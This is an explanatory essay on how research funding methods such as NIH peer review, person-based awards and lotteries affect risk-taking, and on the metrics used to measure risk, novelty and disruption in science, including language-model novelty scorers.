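# How research funding methods affect scientific diversity and risk-taking, and what the evidence means for AI safety philanthropy

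## How is research money allocated, and why might the method matter?

Governments, charities and companies pay for scientific research, mostly in universities and research institutes. Funders of academic science usually allocate this money through project grants. Researchers describe a piece of work in advance, other researchers score the proposals, and a funder pays for those that score best. The United States built its version of this system, known as grant peer review, in the late 1940s, and agencies around the world copied it. Critics have long argued that it pushes scientists towards work that is sure to succeed, and funders have tried alternatives ranging from long-term support for selected researchers to lotteries. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and biology, but the debate now extends to much younger fields, including AI safety (research on preventing serious harm from advanced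 AI), where a few philanthropic funders provide most of the money.

### One application, from proposal to renewal

The most studied funding system is that of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a group of 27 institutes and centers. Its standard project grant, the R01, usually lasts three to five years. *NIH Peer Review* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012) puts the average award at $1.7 million over the life of the grant.

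An R01 proposal typically has three aims. Reviewers weigh preliminary results heavily, so according to Azoulay and colleagues, it is not unusual for applicants to have finished two of the aims before applying. The grant then partly rewards work already done, and the money pays for preliminary work for the next application. This suits established laboratories better than newcomers, who have no earlier grant to pay for preliminary results.

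NIH sends the proposal to a panel of scientists from related fields. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the procedure. At least three members write critiques and score the proposal from 1 to 9, where 1 is best. The panel normally discusses the better-scoring half of its applications. Every member then votes, and NIH averages the votes into one score, which it often converts into a percentile rank. A rank of 7 means that about 7% of comparable applications did better. With more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) cut the share that most panels discuss to 30–35%.

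For many years, the score largely determined which applications NIH funded. Azoulay and colleagues described NIH units funding applications in order of score until the budget ran out. About half of the institutes set a funding line, or "payline", though they made exceptions on both sides of it. NIH (2025) told its institutes to stop relying on paylines from January 2026. Staff now draw up a plan that weighs the reviews against the institute's priorities, the applicant's career stage and the geographic spread of money, and the institute's director decides. In August 2026, NIH proposed going further by withholding the numerical score from applicants and even its own program staff, who would learn only whether an application was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed". That October, the Society for Neuroscience objected that this would make peer review more of an eligibility screen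 (SfN, 2026). The published research on R01s mostly covers the older system, in which the score had more influence.

NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that the success rate of applications for the R01 and its close equivalents fell from 21.6% in 2023 to 18.7% in 2024 and 13.0% in 2025, when 42,022 applications yielded 5,471 awards. A February 2026 NIH post counts people instead, which gives higher rates because one person can submit several applications. By that measure, the share of established investigators who won a new grant fell from 31.9% in 2023 to 19.6% in 2025, and the share of early-stage investigators fell from 29.8% to 18.9%. Applications rose in 2025, but part of the drop came from NIH paying for more grants in full at the start, which uses up one year's budget on several years of work. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report from AAMC,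 the US association of medical colleges, estimates that such awards rose from 10% of competitive project grants in 2024 to 25% in 2025, then fell to 22% in 2026. The total number of competitive grants of all kinds nearly recovered in 2026, so the 2025 success rate may be a low point, although application numbers have kept rising.

When the grant ends, the researcher competes again. Azoulay and colleagues retell the case of Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah who applied to NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two that built on his earlier work but thought the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance. NIH funded the grant and strongly advised him to drop the third project, but he put nearly all his effort into it. It worked within four years, NIH renewed the grant, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. Capecchi later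 wrote that the funding "would have come to an abrupt end" if the data had not come in time.

The R01 gave Capecchi more freedom than its paperwork implies, since he could spend the money on a project that the reviewers had rejected. The risk was that the grant would not be renewed. His example is also a success story, and scientists who took the same risk and lost their laboratories rarely get to tell theirs.

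### Other ways to hand out money

Funders have several alternatives to the project grant, and many of them run more than one at once.

- A person-based award supports a researcher, who may change direction without asking the funder; the best-known program belongs to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder.
- Under partial randomization, the funder draws lots among applications that reviewers have judged good enough.
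- A fast grant asks for a short application and brings a decision within days or a few weeks.
- Some funders let a program officer, an employee who manages a set of grants, choose the winners.
- Institutional core funding goes to a university or institute as a lump sum, and the people who run the place divide it up.

NIH uses more than one method. About a tenth of its budget supports scientists in its own laboratories, who get long-term funding and considerable freedom. In October, NIH (2026) announced that it would use its person-based award, the R35, more widely.

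### Exploration, exploitation and the portfolio argument

The standard way to think about how funding methods might affect science is the trade-off between exploitation and exploration, which the organization theorist James March named in 1991. Exploitation means getting more out of a method or topic that already works, while exploration means trying something whose value nobody knows yet. Exploration usually does worse in the short run, and its benefits come from what people can do afterwards with what they find.

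Suppose a laboratory has two grant periods. Its familiar method yields one useful result per period. A new method has a one-in-four chance of working, and yields three results per period if it works and none if it fails. Over one period, the familiar method is better, with 1 result against an average of 0.75. Over two periods, trying the new method first is better, because the laboratory can return to the familiar one after a failure. It gets six results a quarter of the time and one result otherwise, an average of 2.25 against 2 for the familiar method alone.

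Now add a funder that refuses to renew a grant without results. Failure in the first period leaves the laboratory with nothing in the second, the average falls to 1.5, and a sensible scientist sticks with the familiar method. The funder need not dislike risky work for this to happen. And from the funder's side the new method is still worth 2.25, because the money it takes from the failed laboratory can go to another one that uses the familiar method. The cost of failure falls almost entirely on the scientist. (The numbers are invented, and they understate the problem, since losing a laboratory is worse than publishing nothing for a few years.)

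A funder with many projects is also hurt less when any one of them fails. If each project has a 10% chance of success, a scientist with only one has a 90% chance of ending up with nothing. A funder with a hundred expects ten successes, and its chance of having none is about 1 in 38,000. A funder with only ten still has a 35% chance of no successes.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind made the best-known theoretical case for public risk-bearing in a 1970 paper on government investment. Their result concerns spreading one project's risk over many taxpayers, not pooling many projects. The amount a cautious person would pay to avoid a small gamble grows roughly with the square of the stake. If *n* people share a gamble equally, the risk therefore costs each of them about 1/*n*² of what it would cost one person holding the whole gamble, and the total is about 1/*n*. With millions of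 taxpayers that is close to zero, so Arrow and Lind concluded that a government should judge such projects by their average return and ignore the risk.

Both arguments depend on risks being independent. Arrow and Lind's argument requires the project's return to be unrelated to taxpayers' other income, and pooling requires projects that fail for different reasons. If a hundred projects all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being right, there is at least a 90% chance that they all fail. Neither argument gives a funder a reason to take risks for their own sake, so a long shot still has to offer an average return as good as the safe project's.

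### Why funders stay cautious anyway

The portfolio argument applies to a whole budget, but officials have to answer for individual grants. In its 2025 announcement, NIH promised to "strengthen accountability" and cited good stewardship of taxpayers' money. Adams, Aklin and colleagues (2026) report in *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives* that the new strategy requires institutes to document internally how each funded application fits agency priorities. That is reasonable to ask of people who spend public money. But a failed grant is on record under somebody's name, while a breakthrough that the funder turned away usually leaves no trace, so officials who want to avoid blame have more reason to worry about funding failures than about missing breakthroughs.

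Reviewers also have reasons to favor safe proposals. A panel member sees one batch of proposals, has no portfolio to balance, and gets no credit if a risky project succeeds. Azoulay and colleagues add that emerging fields can struggle to find reviewers with the right expertise, and that the emphasis on preliminary data favors work whose outcome is already partly known. Averaging scores also works against proposals that divide the panel. If half the panel gives a proposal the best score of 1 and the other half gives it a 5, its average is 3, and it ranks behind a proposal that everyone gave a lukewarm 2.

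Applicants may be the most cautious of the three. Many US medical researchers live on "soft money", meaning that their salaries come from their grants and their departments owe them little once a start-up package runs out. According to the February 2026 NIH figures, 8,740 applicants in 2025 had held a substantial NIH grant before and faced having none the following year unless they won a new competition. Of these, 1,475 (16.9%) won a new R01-type award, though some of the others may have had renewals or other grants. In The Transmitter's *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience related grants in 2025*, Joshua Jacobs, a biomedical engineer at Columbia University, said he had a proposal with a "7 percent" score that he was sure NIH would have funded in earlier years. He did not know whether to start closing down projects.

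If applicants expect reviewers to be cautious, they will leave their boldest ideas out of their proposals. A funder could then tell its panels to reward risk and see little change, because applicants aren't submitting risky proposals. Studies of how reviewers score applications also miss these ideas, because they cover only submitted proposals.

The harsh system has a serious defense. Researchers supported by NIH's external grants have won more than 75 Nobel prizes, and Azoulay and colleagues accept that the pressure may be good, as long as it rewards the quality of ideas. They worry that it also rewards skill at writing applications and attention to scientific fashion.

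### Metascience

Metascience is the scientific study of how people fund, organize and carry out science. It involves economists, sociologists, data scientists and a growing number of funders who want to test their own procedures. In 2024, the UK government set up the UK Metascience Unit inside both UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, and the department responsible for science. The unit has £49 million for 2026 to 2030, according to UKRI's *UK Metascience Unit*, to pay for outside research grants and experiments on UKRI's own funding processes, including large randomized trials.

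The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) is a consortium of funders and researchers that works closely with the unit. Among other subjects, it studies distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. RoRI's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience* reports that the government will extend the method to all of UKRI's research councils, after trials suggested it could halve the wait for a decision. *Eighteen ways of looking at metascience* (Wilsdon, 2026) describes RoRI's November 2026 survey of metascience in 18 countries as the fullest account so far.

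Metascience has skeptics. Times Higher Education's *Scholars 'not yet convinced by metascience movement'* reports that interviewees in the RoRI survey described grant reviewers in Australia who were "actively hostile" to metascience research. In the United States, where the National Science Foundation opened an Office of Metascience in 2026, some researchers fear that the government will use it to interfere in funding decisions. Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 4*, quotes Berna Devezer of the University of Idaho, who calls a centralized metascience unit "a fundamentally misguided idea" because science is too varied to optimize from one place. Another problem is that funders commission a fair amount of the research on funding and have some interest in positive findings about their own new schemes.

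### How researchers study funding, and what each design can prove

The effect of funding is hard to measure because funders try to pick the best people. Funded researchers would probably outperform unfunded ones even if the money did nothing, and a simple comparison of the two groups mixes this selection effect with the effect of the money.

A randomized experiment is the cleanest way to deal with the gap. If a coin toss decides whether each of several hundred applicants gets an award, the two groups will be alike on average in talent, ambition and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the award caused the difference. The finding holds for the people in the pool but may not hold for others. Comparing winners with losers also misses some effects of a funding method, such as a lottery attracting different applicants.

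Funders seldom award grants at random, but a funding line can have a similar effect for applicants close to it. If the line falls at the 15th percentile, applicants at 14 and 16 are probably about equally good (NIH acknowledges in its own notice that its scores have "imperfect discriminative ability"), yet only one gets the money. Economists call the comparison of these near-winners and near-losers a regression discontinuity design, and it comes close to an experiment. *Alternative Models of Research Funding*, by Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, cites one such study, in which near-winners later received more than twice as much funding as near-losers, partly because the near-losers stopped applying. The method can show what a grant does for applicants near the line but not for the strongest applicants, and it is less reliable when staff make many exceptions. NIH's move away from funding lines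 will probably make the method harder to use on future R01s.

When grants are awarded without a lottery or a score cutoff, researchers often build a matched comparison. They pair each funded scientist with an unfunded one of similar age, field and publication record, then follow both. This removes differences that appear in the data, but not those the data doesn't record, such as something a committee may have noticed when interviewing the candidates.

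Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Suppose funded scientists go from four papers a year to seven after an award, while a comparison group goes from three to five over the same years. The estimated effect of the award is the first group's gain of three minus the second group's gain of two, or one paper a year. This removes any fixed difference between the groups. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the award, which is false if the funder is good at picking people whose output was about to rise anyway. Researchers can check whether the trends matched before the award, but that doesn't show they would have kept matching without it.

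Surveys of scientists can reveal things that grant records don't contain, such as projects they wanted to do but never proposed. But surveys are weak evidence about behavior, because people misjudge what they would do with different funding, and those with a grievance may be more likely to reply. For example, Scientific American's *How to fix science* repeats a figure from a 2018 survey, in which researchers estimated from memory that they spent more than 40% of their time on administration.

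Effects on rare outcomes are hard to detect with any of the five designs. Suppose a new funding method doubled the share of grants that lead to a major breakthrough, from 1% to 2%. By the usual statistical conventions, an experiment would need roughly 2,300 grants in each group, or 4,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. NIH made only 5,471 R01-type awards in all of 2025. Most studies therefore count more common outcomes, such as highly cited papers or unusual combinations of earlier work.

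## How can risk-taking, novelty and diversity in research be measured?

Researchers who study the same grants can reach opposite conclusions if they use different measures. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, found that NIH was less likely to renew grants that looked risky on any of four measures, but more likely to renew grants that looked novel. Researchers who used novelty as a stand-in for risk would have concluded that NIH favors risky research. The four risk measures correlate only weakly with one another, so a new funding scheme could raise risk-taking on one measure but not the others.

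### Risk is not novelty

Azoulay and Greenblatt use "risk" to mean uncertainty about whether a project will succeed. They keep this separate from the value of success. The Human Genome Project, for example, was very likely to succeed when it started, and people expected the results to matter a great deal. Following the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan, they distinguish four kinds of risk:

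- Scientific risk, in the narrow sense, is the chance that nature gives the wrong answer. Early cancer immunotherapy had a lot of it, because a treatment that attacked tumors but spared normal tissue looked very hard to find.
- Execution risk is the chance that the team can't carry out the planned work. When researchers set out to make insulin with gene splicing in the late 1970s, the basic technique already existed, but getting cells to produce a correctly folded protein was difficult.
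- Competitive risk is the chance that somebody else gets there first. The insulin teams had this problem too, since the company Genentech was racing a group at the University of California, San Francisco.
- Career risk is the chance that peers dismiss the work even if it succeeds. Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence for handwashing contradicted the medical opinion of the mid-19th century.

Novelty is how far research departs from previously published work, and novel research can carry little scientific or execution risk. In 1984, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, contradicting decades of medical teaching that blamed stress and acid. The idea was very new, but the test was simple. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis. Research can also be risky without being novel. For example, a tenth attempt at a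 vaccine that nine laboratories have failed to make is risky but not new. A cautious funder that wants to look innovative can therefore pick novel projects that will probably work.

### Measuring risk from publications

Nobody can observe how likely a project was to succeed when it began, so researchers infer it from the papers that came out.

One approach is to look for **tail outcomes**, an unusual number of both hits and flops. Azoulay and Greenblatt rank each paper by citations against others of the same age, then subtract the percentile of a grant's worst paper from that of its best. A grant with papers at the 98th, 60th and 5th percentiles scores 93, while one with papers at the 60th, 55th and 50th scores 10. Researchers can also count hits and flops separately, as Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso did in their 2011 study of HHMI investigators.

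The gap between the best and worst papers tends to grow with the number of papers, even when the risk is the same. If percentiles were random, the gap would average 33 points for two papers and 82 points for ten. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore repeat their analysis with controls for the number of papers. These controls shrink some estimates but don't change the pattern.

Unpublished failures are a harder problem. As Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge, a project that truly failed is more likely to go unpublished than to appear in a minor journal. They also have to leave out grants that produced no papers, because most of their measures can't be computed without papers. A study of risk-taking therefore omits some of the grants that failed most completely, and the "failures" it includes are mostly papers that few people cited.

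The **disruption index**, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed in 2017, is meant to separate work that displaces earlier research from work that builds on it. It sorts later papers, usually those from the next five years, into three groups:

- *F* is the number that cite the focal paper but none of its references.
- *B* is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
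- *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper.

The index is (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*), and it runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the focal paper (*F*), two cite it together with its references (*B*), and two cite only its references (*R*), the index is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper scores −0.22, although it underlies a standard method for calculating the properties of molecules and materials, so a low score doesn't mean a paper was unimportant.

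The result depends heavily on the reference list. If the focal paper in the example had also cited a popular methods paper that 90 further papers cite, *R* would be 92 and the index would fall to 4 / 100 = 0.04. If the reference list were missing from the database, the two papers in *B* would move to *F*, the two in *R* would drop out, and the index would be 8 / 8 = 1, the highest possible score. Some researchers leave out *R*, which gives 0.5 in the original example, but this variant is just as vulnerable to missing references.

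The other two measures use keywords. Indexers at the US National Library of Medicine tag each biomedical paper with about 12 keywords from a fixed list of more than 29,000, and researchers look at which pairs appear together. **Pivoting** is the share of keyword pairs in a grant's papers that are absent from the scientist's own papers of the previous five years. **Standing out** is the share of pairs that no other funded researcher used in a grant abstract for the same NIH institute, review panel and year.

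For example, a hypothetical paper with the keywords mice, insulin, obesity and gut bacteria has six keyword pairs. If the scientist has often combined the first three but has never worked on gut bacteria, three of the six pairs are new to them, so pivoting is 0.5. If only the pair of insulin and gut bacteria is missing from the other abstracts, standing out is 1/6, or about 0.17.

Both keyword measures are closer to career risk than to the chance that an experiment fails. None of the four measures captures competitive risk well, and a scientist who stands out may face less of it because nobody else is working on the same thing.

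These measures are also slow. A five-year grant awarded in 2026 could still produce papers in 2032, and the disruption index needs five years of citations, so the last scores would arrive in 2037. The measures have also had little validation. Azoulay (2023) presented an earlier version of the four measures in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*. He wrote that nobody had validated them with outside data and asked how they compare with expert judgments of risk.

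### The dispute over declining disruption

The disruption index is best known for its use in a study of long-term trends rather than individual grants. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average score of papers and patents had fallen steeply since the middle of the 20th century, based on 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. People often cite the result as evidence that science has become too cautious.

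Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline to references missing from the data. As in the example above, any cited paper without recorded references scores exactly 1, and such papers are more common in the early years of the data. A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from the original charts, but the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank. They also checked the originals of 100 papers with no recorded references and found that 93 had references.

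Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that about 20% of the critics' main dataset wasn't research. It included editorials, obituaries and some children's books, which have no references in the first place. Of the 100 papers that the critics checked, 48 were also in the database behind the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references recorded there. When Park and colleagues excluded every paper without references from the critics' data, average disruption still fell by 15.53 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

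*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026, and neither side has conceded. VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, quotes Vincent Ginis saying that "almost the entire decline" disappears, though he does not claim that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, quotes Funk saying that the decline "holds every time". The critics' published title is milder than their 2024 draft's, claiming only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline.

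Part of the disagreement seems to be about scale. Most papers score close to zero, so by Park and colleagues' figures a rise of 0.082 would lift a mid-ranked paper to the 93rd percentile. A decline that looks nearly flat on the index's scale can therefore be a large fall in rank. Calling the fall real is reasonable, but "collapse" seems too strong.

Other evidence mostly favors some decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) reviews the published studies and concludes that they consistently point to a decline. Many of them use the same kind of citation data, so they are not independent, but Park and colleagues also cite studies based on the text of papers and on product similarity. However, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) describes a reanalysis of patents by Macher and colleagues, who filled in missing citations and found disruption rising in several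 areas of computing and information technology. The decline is also in the average, since the number of highly disruptive papers held steady for decades while the total grew, according to Axios' *What's slowing down disruptive science* (2023).

Even if the decline is real, grant review may not have caused it, because team sizes and citation habits changed over the same decades. The dispute matters less for studies that compare grants from the same period. Azoulay and Greenblatt use only original research articles and rank each one against papers published in the same year, which removes most of the long-run trend. But they score each grant by its most disruptive paper, so one paper with a missing reference list could make an ordinary grant look very disruptive.

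Many researchers now leave out papers without references. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026), for example, computes the index only for papers that have both references and later citations. This removes most of the false scores, but also the occasional original paper that really had nothing to cite.

### Measuring novelty

Novelty measures compare a paper with earlier work, so in principle they don't need later citations. The simplest ones use the **age of keywords**. Azoulay and Greenblatt measure the share of a grant's keyword pairs that first appeared anywhere in the biomedical literature within the previous three years. In the invented paper above, suppose somebody first combined obesity with gut bacteria two years ago and the other five pairs are old. The paper's novelty is then 1/6, compared with 0.5 for pivoting, so the work is much newer to the scientist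 than to the field. Keyword measures can detect a new idea late, because the idea has no keyword of its own until the library adds one. Some researchers look for new two-word phrases in titles and abstracts instead.

A second family uses **unusual combinations of cited journals**. The idea is that a paper citing both an immunology journal and a computer graphics journal is probably joining ideas that people rarely join. Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, counted how often each pair of journals appeared together in reference lists. They then compared that count with what they got after randomly shuffling the citations:

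*z* = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling

If a pair appears 30 times, and shuffling gives an average of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, its *z* is −2, which makes it unusual. Each paper has many pairs, so Uzzi and colleagues used the median *z* to indicate how conventional a paper was and the 10th percentile to indicate how unusual its least conventional combinations were. The papers most likely to become highly cited were mostly conventional, with a few unusual combinations.

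Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, counted only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. They gave more weight to pairs that were further apart, as judged by how little the two journals overlapped in the other journals cited alongside them:

novelty = sum over new pairs of (1 − similarity of the two journals)

A paper with two new pairs, whose similarities are 0.1 and 0.6, scores 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but not in the first few years. A funder that judged its grants on early citations would therefore undervalue such work. The two journal measures also have weaknesses, because longer reference lists contain more pairs and an author can cite a distant journal for a routine statistical test.

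The third approach measures the **distance between texts**. A language model turns each paper into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. Researchers often calculate the distance as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point the same way and about 1 when the papers have nothing in common. A paper far from all earlier papers counts as novel.

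*Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) refines this by comparing how empty the area around a paper is with how empty the areas around its neighbors are. The method ranked a novel item above a non-novel one about 82% of the time in computer science and about 77% in biomedicine, but the test sets were built without expert labels.

Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested the same method by adding material to the earlier literature and checking whether a paper's novelty score fell, as it should. When they added a copy or paraphrase of the whole paper, the score almost always fell. When they reworded a quarter of the paper's claims and scattered them among several earlier papers, it fell only 53% of the time. The score from a simpler measure, the distance to the nearest earlier paper, fell 66% of the time. Text distance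 is therefore good at detecting copies but poor at detecting ideas that have already appeared in pieces across several papers.

### Can language models judge novelty?

Since 2025, many new indicators have used a language model to read and judge papers. *NoveltyScope* (2026), for example, retrieves related papers, compares their tasks and contributions with those of the new paper, and assigns it one of five novelty labels.

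Language models did poorly in early tests of judging novelty. *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper* (2025) reports that the models gave every paper the top novelty score, regardless of what experts had said. Those models are now more than a year old, but *NovBench* (2026), which used 1,684 pairs of papers and reviews from a language-processing conference, still found that current models had a limited understanding of novelty.

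The largest comparison of novelty measures with expert ratings is the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, which UKRI's Metascience Unit ran with several partners, including the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. According to the challenge's 2025 launch page, few people outside metascience used novelty measures, mainly because the measures had not been validated at scale and across fields. *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot novel scientific research* (Anajama, 2026) reports that more than 41,000 experts rated 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines, and 30 teams tried to predict the ratings. The winner was LENS, a language-model system from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany that checks a paper's full text and references.

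This is much better evidence than earlier indicators had, but Anajama reports only that LENS came closest to the experts, not how close it came. The papers were also already published, whereas funders judge proposals.

Expert ratings may not be a reliable standard either. Liu and Zhai tested systems on papers that reviewers at a major machine learning conference had rated as clearly high or clearly low in novelty. Only one system, a language model that read each paper alongside related work, matched the reviewers well. Its correlation with their ratings of technical novelty was 0.69, while the other systems stayed at 0.18 or below. The correlation barely changed when Liu and Zhai replaced the related work with that of a random other paper, and it fell to almost zero among accepted papers only. The model was apparently judging whether the paper looked good, and the reviewers' novelty ratings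 largely reflected the same judgment. LENS could have matched its experts partly in this way, and the challenge's organizers are still analyzing what the experts meant by novelty.

A polished text can also fool these systems. In *Can AI tell if your research is actually new?*, Arleo describes giving the tool he entered in the challenge a fabricated paper with invented units, misapplied physics and no data. It scored 0.70, or "moderately novel". The score fell to 0.40 after he added a check for evidence, but he has not yet compared the tool's scores with expert judgments. If funders relied on such a tool, applicants would have a reason to write to score well on it. RAND Europe lists perverse incentives among the risks it plans to study in its *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge*.

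Metascience does not yet have an agreed set of measures, according to UKRI's 2026 funding call, *Metascience sandpit*. UKRI planned to spend up to £3 million on projects to develop and test indicators, all due to finish by September 2027.

### Measuring the diversity of topics

Risk and novelty describe single projects, while diversity describes a whole portfolio or field. The usual measure of diversity is the Herfindahl index, the sum of each topic's squared share of funding. It equals 1 when all the money goes to one topic and gets smaller as the money spreads out.

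Suppose two funders each make ten equal grants across the same four topics. The first gives seven grants to one topic and one to each of the others, so its concentration index, the sum of the squared shares, is 0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.52. The second splits its grants 3, 3, 2 and 2, so its index is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.26. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally funded topics that would be just as concentrated, about 1.9 for the first funder and 3.8 for the second. The same formula works for shares of money among researchers or funders.

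The index depends on how the analyst divides research into topics. Merging the second funder's two smallest topics would raise its index from 0.26 to 0.34 without changing any grants. The index also treats all topics as equally different, so four kinds of cancer research count as no less diverse than cancer, astronomy, linguistics and soil science. Some researchers correct for this by weighting each pair of topics by the distance between them. Neither version shows whether seemingly different projects rest on the same assumption, which matters most for the portfolio argument.

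Funders that report on the diversity of their grants often mean the sex, ethnicity, career stage or location of the people who hold them. This information is easy to collect and worth tracking for several reasons, including fairness. In its 2026 call, UKRI promised to seek a spread of disciplines, career paths, career stages, locations and types of organization. Of these, only discipline directly describes what people study. Scientists with different backgrounds may well choose different questions, but testing that requires measuring their topics. The two funders above could have grantees with identical demographics even if one spent 70% of its money on a single topic.

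## Does grant peer review penalize risky or novel research?

Grant peer review probably penalizes risky research, although nobody has shown how much of the penalty is a mistake. The evidence on novelty is more mixed. NIH renewed novel grants more often than ordinary ones, but reviewers in a seed-grant competition at a US medical school marked down the most novel proposals.

Grant peer review could penalize risky or novel research because reviewers dislike risk, funders average scores, or applicants hold back their boldest ideas. Experiments provide decent evidence that reviewers mark down risk. Averaging certainly hurts proposals that reviewers disagree about, but it seems to change only a minority of funding decisions. Self-censorship could matter more than both, but the evidence for it is the weakest because nobody records the ideas scientists didn't propose.

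### Risky grants and renewal at NIH

NIH rarely gives outside researchers access to rejected applications, so Azoulay and Greenblatt studied which funded grants it renewed. Their data cover 103,164 R01 grant cycles (single periods of funding between competitions) held by 37,222 scientists from 1980 to 2015. NIH renewed 45.2% of the cycles.

Azoulay and Greenblatt scored each grant cycle on their four risk measures, using the papers that credited the grant. They compared renewal rates after adjusting for the scientist's age, gender, degree, citations and earlier NIH funding, the institution's NIH funding, and the year and length of the grant. They also adjusted for the NIH institute and review panel, so that panels with low renewal rates overall don't distort the comparison. The table shows how much less often NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants than the safest tenth.

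| Risk measure | Gap in renewal rate (percentage points) | Gap relative to the average renewal rate | Gap after also adjusting for papers published (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | 9.5 | 20.5% | 4.3 |
| Disruption | 11.1 | 24.4% | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | 6.9 | 15.2% | 9.2 |
| Standing out | 4.0 | 9.5% | 3.0 |

The largest figure, for disruption, comes mostly from the least disruptive grants. NIH renewed these 8.9 points more often than grants in the middle, but renewed the most disruptive grants only 2.2 points less often. The least disruptive group is also small, because the measure uses each grant's most disruptive paper, and few grants have no paper above the 10th percentile.

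The last column adjusts for how many papers the scientist published and how prestigious the journals were. This more than halves the gap for extreme outcomes and disruption, and widens it for pivoting. It isn't obvious whether to adjust. One reason to do so is that renewal panels look at what a scientist has published, and better scientists may both publish more and take different risks. But if a panel refuses to renew a grant because a risky project yielded three papers where a safe one would have yielded six, that is a penalty for risk, and adjusting for the number of papers would hide it. The reasonable reading is a range of about 3 to 11 points.

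The penalty for pivoting is probably the hardest result to explain away. It doesn't seem to be a punishment for departing from the funded plan, because Azoulay and Greenblatt found that it was about the same whether or not the grant's original abstract had announced a move away from the scientist's earlier work. Even when a scientist made a change of direction that one panel had approved, a later panel was less likely to renew the grant. The general pattern also held across NIH's institutes, stayed roughly stable over the 35 years, and did not fade at a grant's second or third renewal.

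### Why the estimate is a lower bound, and why it isn't causal

Azoulay and Greenblatt call their estimates a lower bound because every grant in the data had already won funding once. If panels rejected the riskiest applications at that stage, the gap in renewals does not include that penalty. The data also leave out grants that produced no papers.

But this argument deals only with missing projects. The gap could also be too large if the measures pick up weak work as well as risky work. A wide spread between a grant's best and worst papers may mean that the scientist gambled, or that some of the work was careless. If it was careless, refusing to renew the grant was sound and had nothing to do with risk.

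Azoulay and Greenblatt describe their results as robust associations and don't claim a causal effect. They found that unmeasured differences between grants would have to influence renewal at least as strongly as all the measured differences together to make the gaps disappear. That is reassuring, but reviewers read a whole proposal, including the reasoning and the preliminary data, while the study has only career records, keywords and citations.

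The measures also describe work from one period, while the panel judges a plan for the next. A scientist who did risky work that failed and then proposed something safe counts as a risk-taker in this analysis. And the data don't distinguish a scientist whose renewal was rejected from one who never applied. Azoulay and Greenblatt think most did apply, since the renewal rate in their 2015 data (35.9%) is close to NIH's published success rate for renewal applications (34.5%).

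All these figures come from the February 2025 version of the paper. In a revised abstract, Azoulay and Greenblatt give no numbers but still report markedly lower renewal rates on all four measures. They now define risk-taking as choosing in advance to work on a project whose possible outcomes are more spread out or less well understood than those of the alternatives. That is a better definition, although their "extreme outcomes" measure is still based on results rather than the scientist's choice. They have also softened one claim, now writing that the penalty "tends to be sharper" for more novel research.

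### Was the penalty too large?

A funder might be right to hold risky grants to a higher standard, so a lower renewal rate for them isn't bad in itself. But Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two kinds of evidence that NIH set that standard too high.

When reviewers know little about what a project might be worth, as with newcomers and new fields, trying it has extra value because the results help them find out. A sensible funder should therefore tolerate more risk in those cases. Azoulay and Greenblatt found the opposite on most of their measures. The penalty for risk-taking was larger for scientists on their first R01 and for those within ten years of their final degree, and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences. More novel work also faced a larger penalty for pivoting and standing out, though not detectably for extreme outcomes or disruption.

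I don't find this decisive, because a reviewer who knows little about somebody should also learn more from each new result.

Even a fair panel could react more strongly to a newcomer's poor papers than to those of a scientist with thirty years of good ones, because it has no earlier record to judge the newcomer by.

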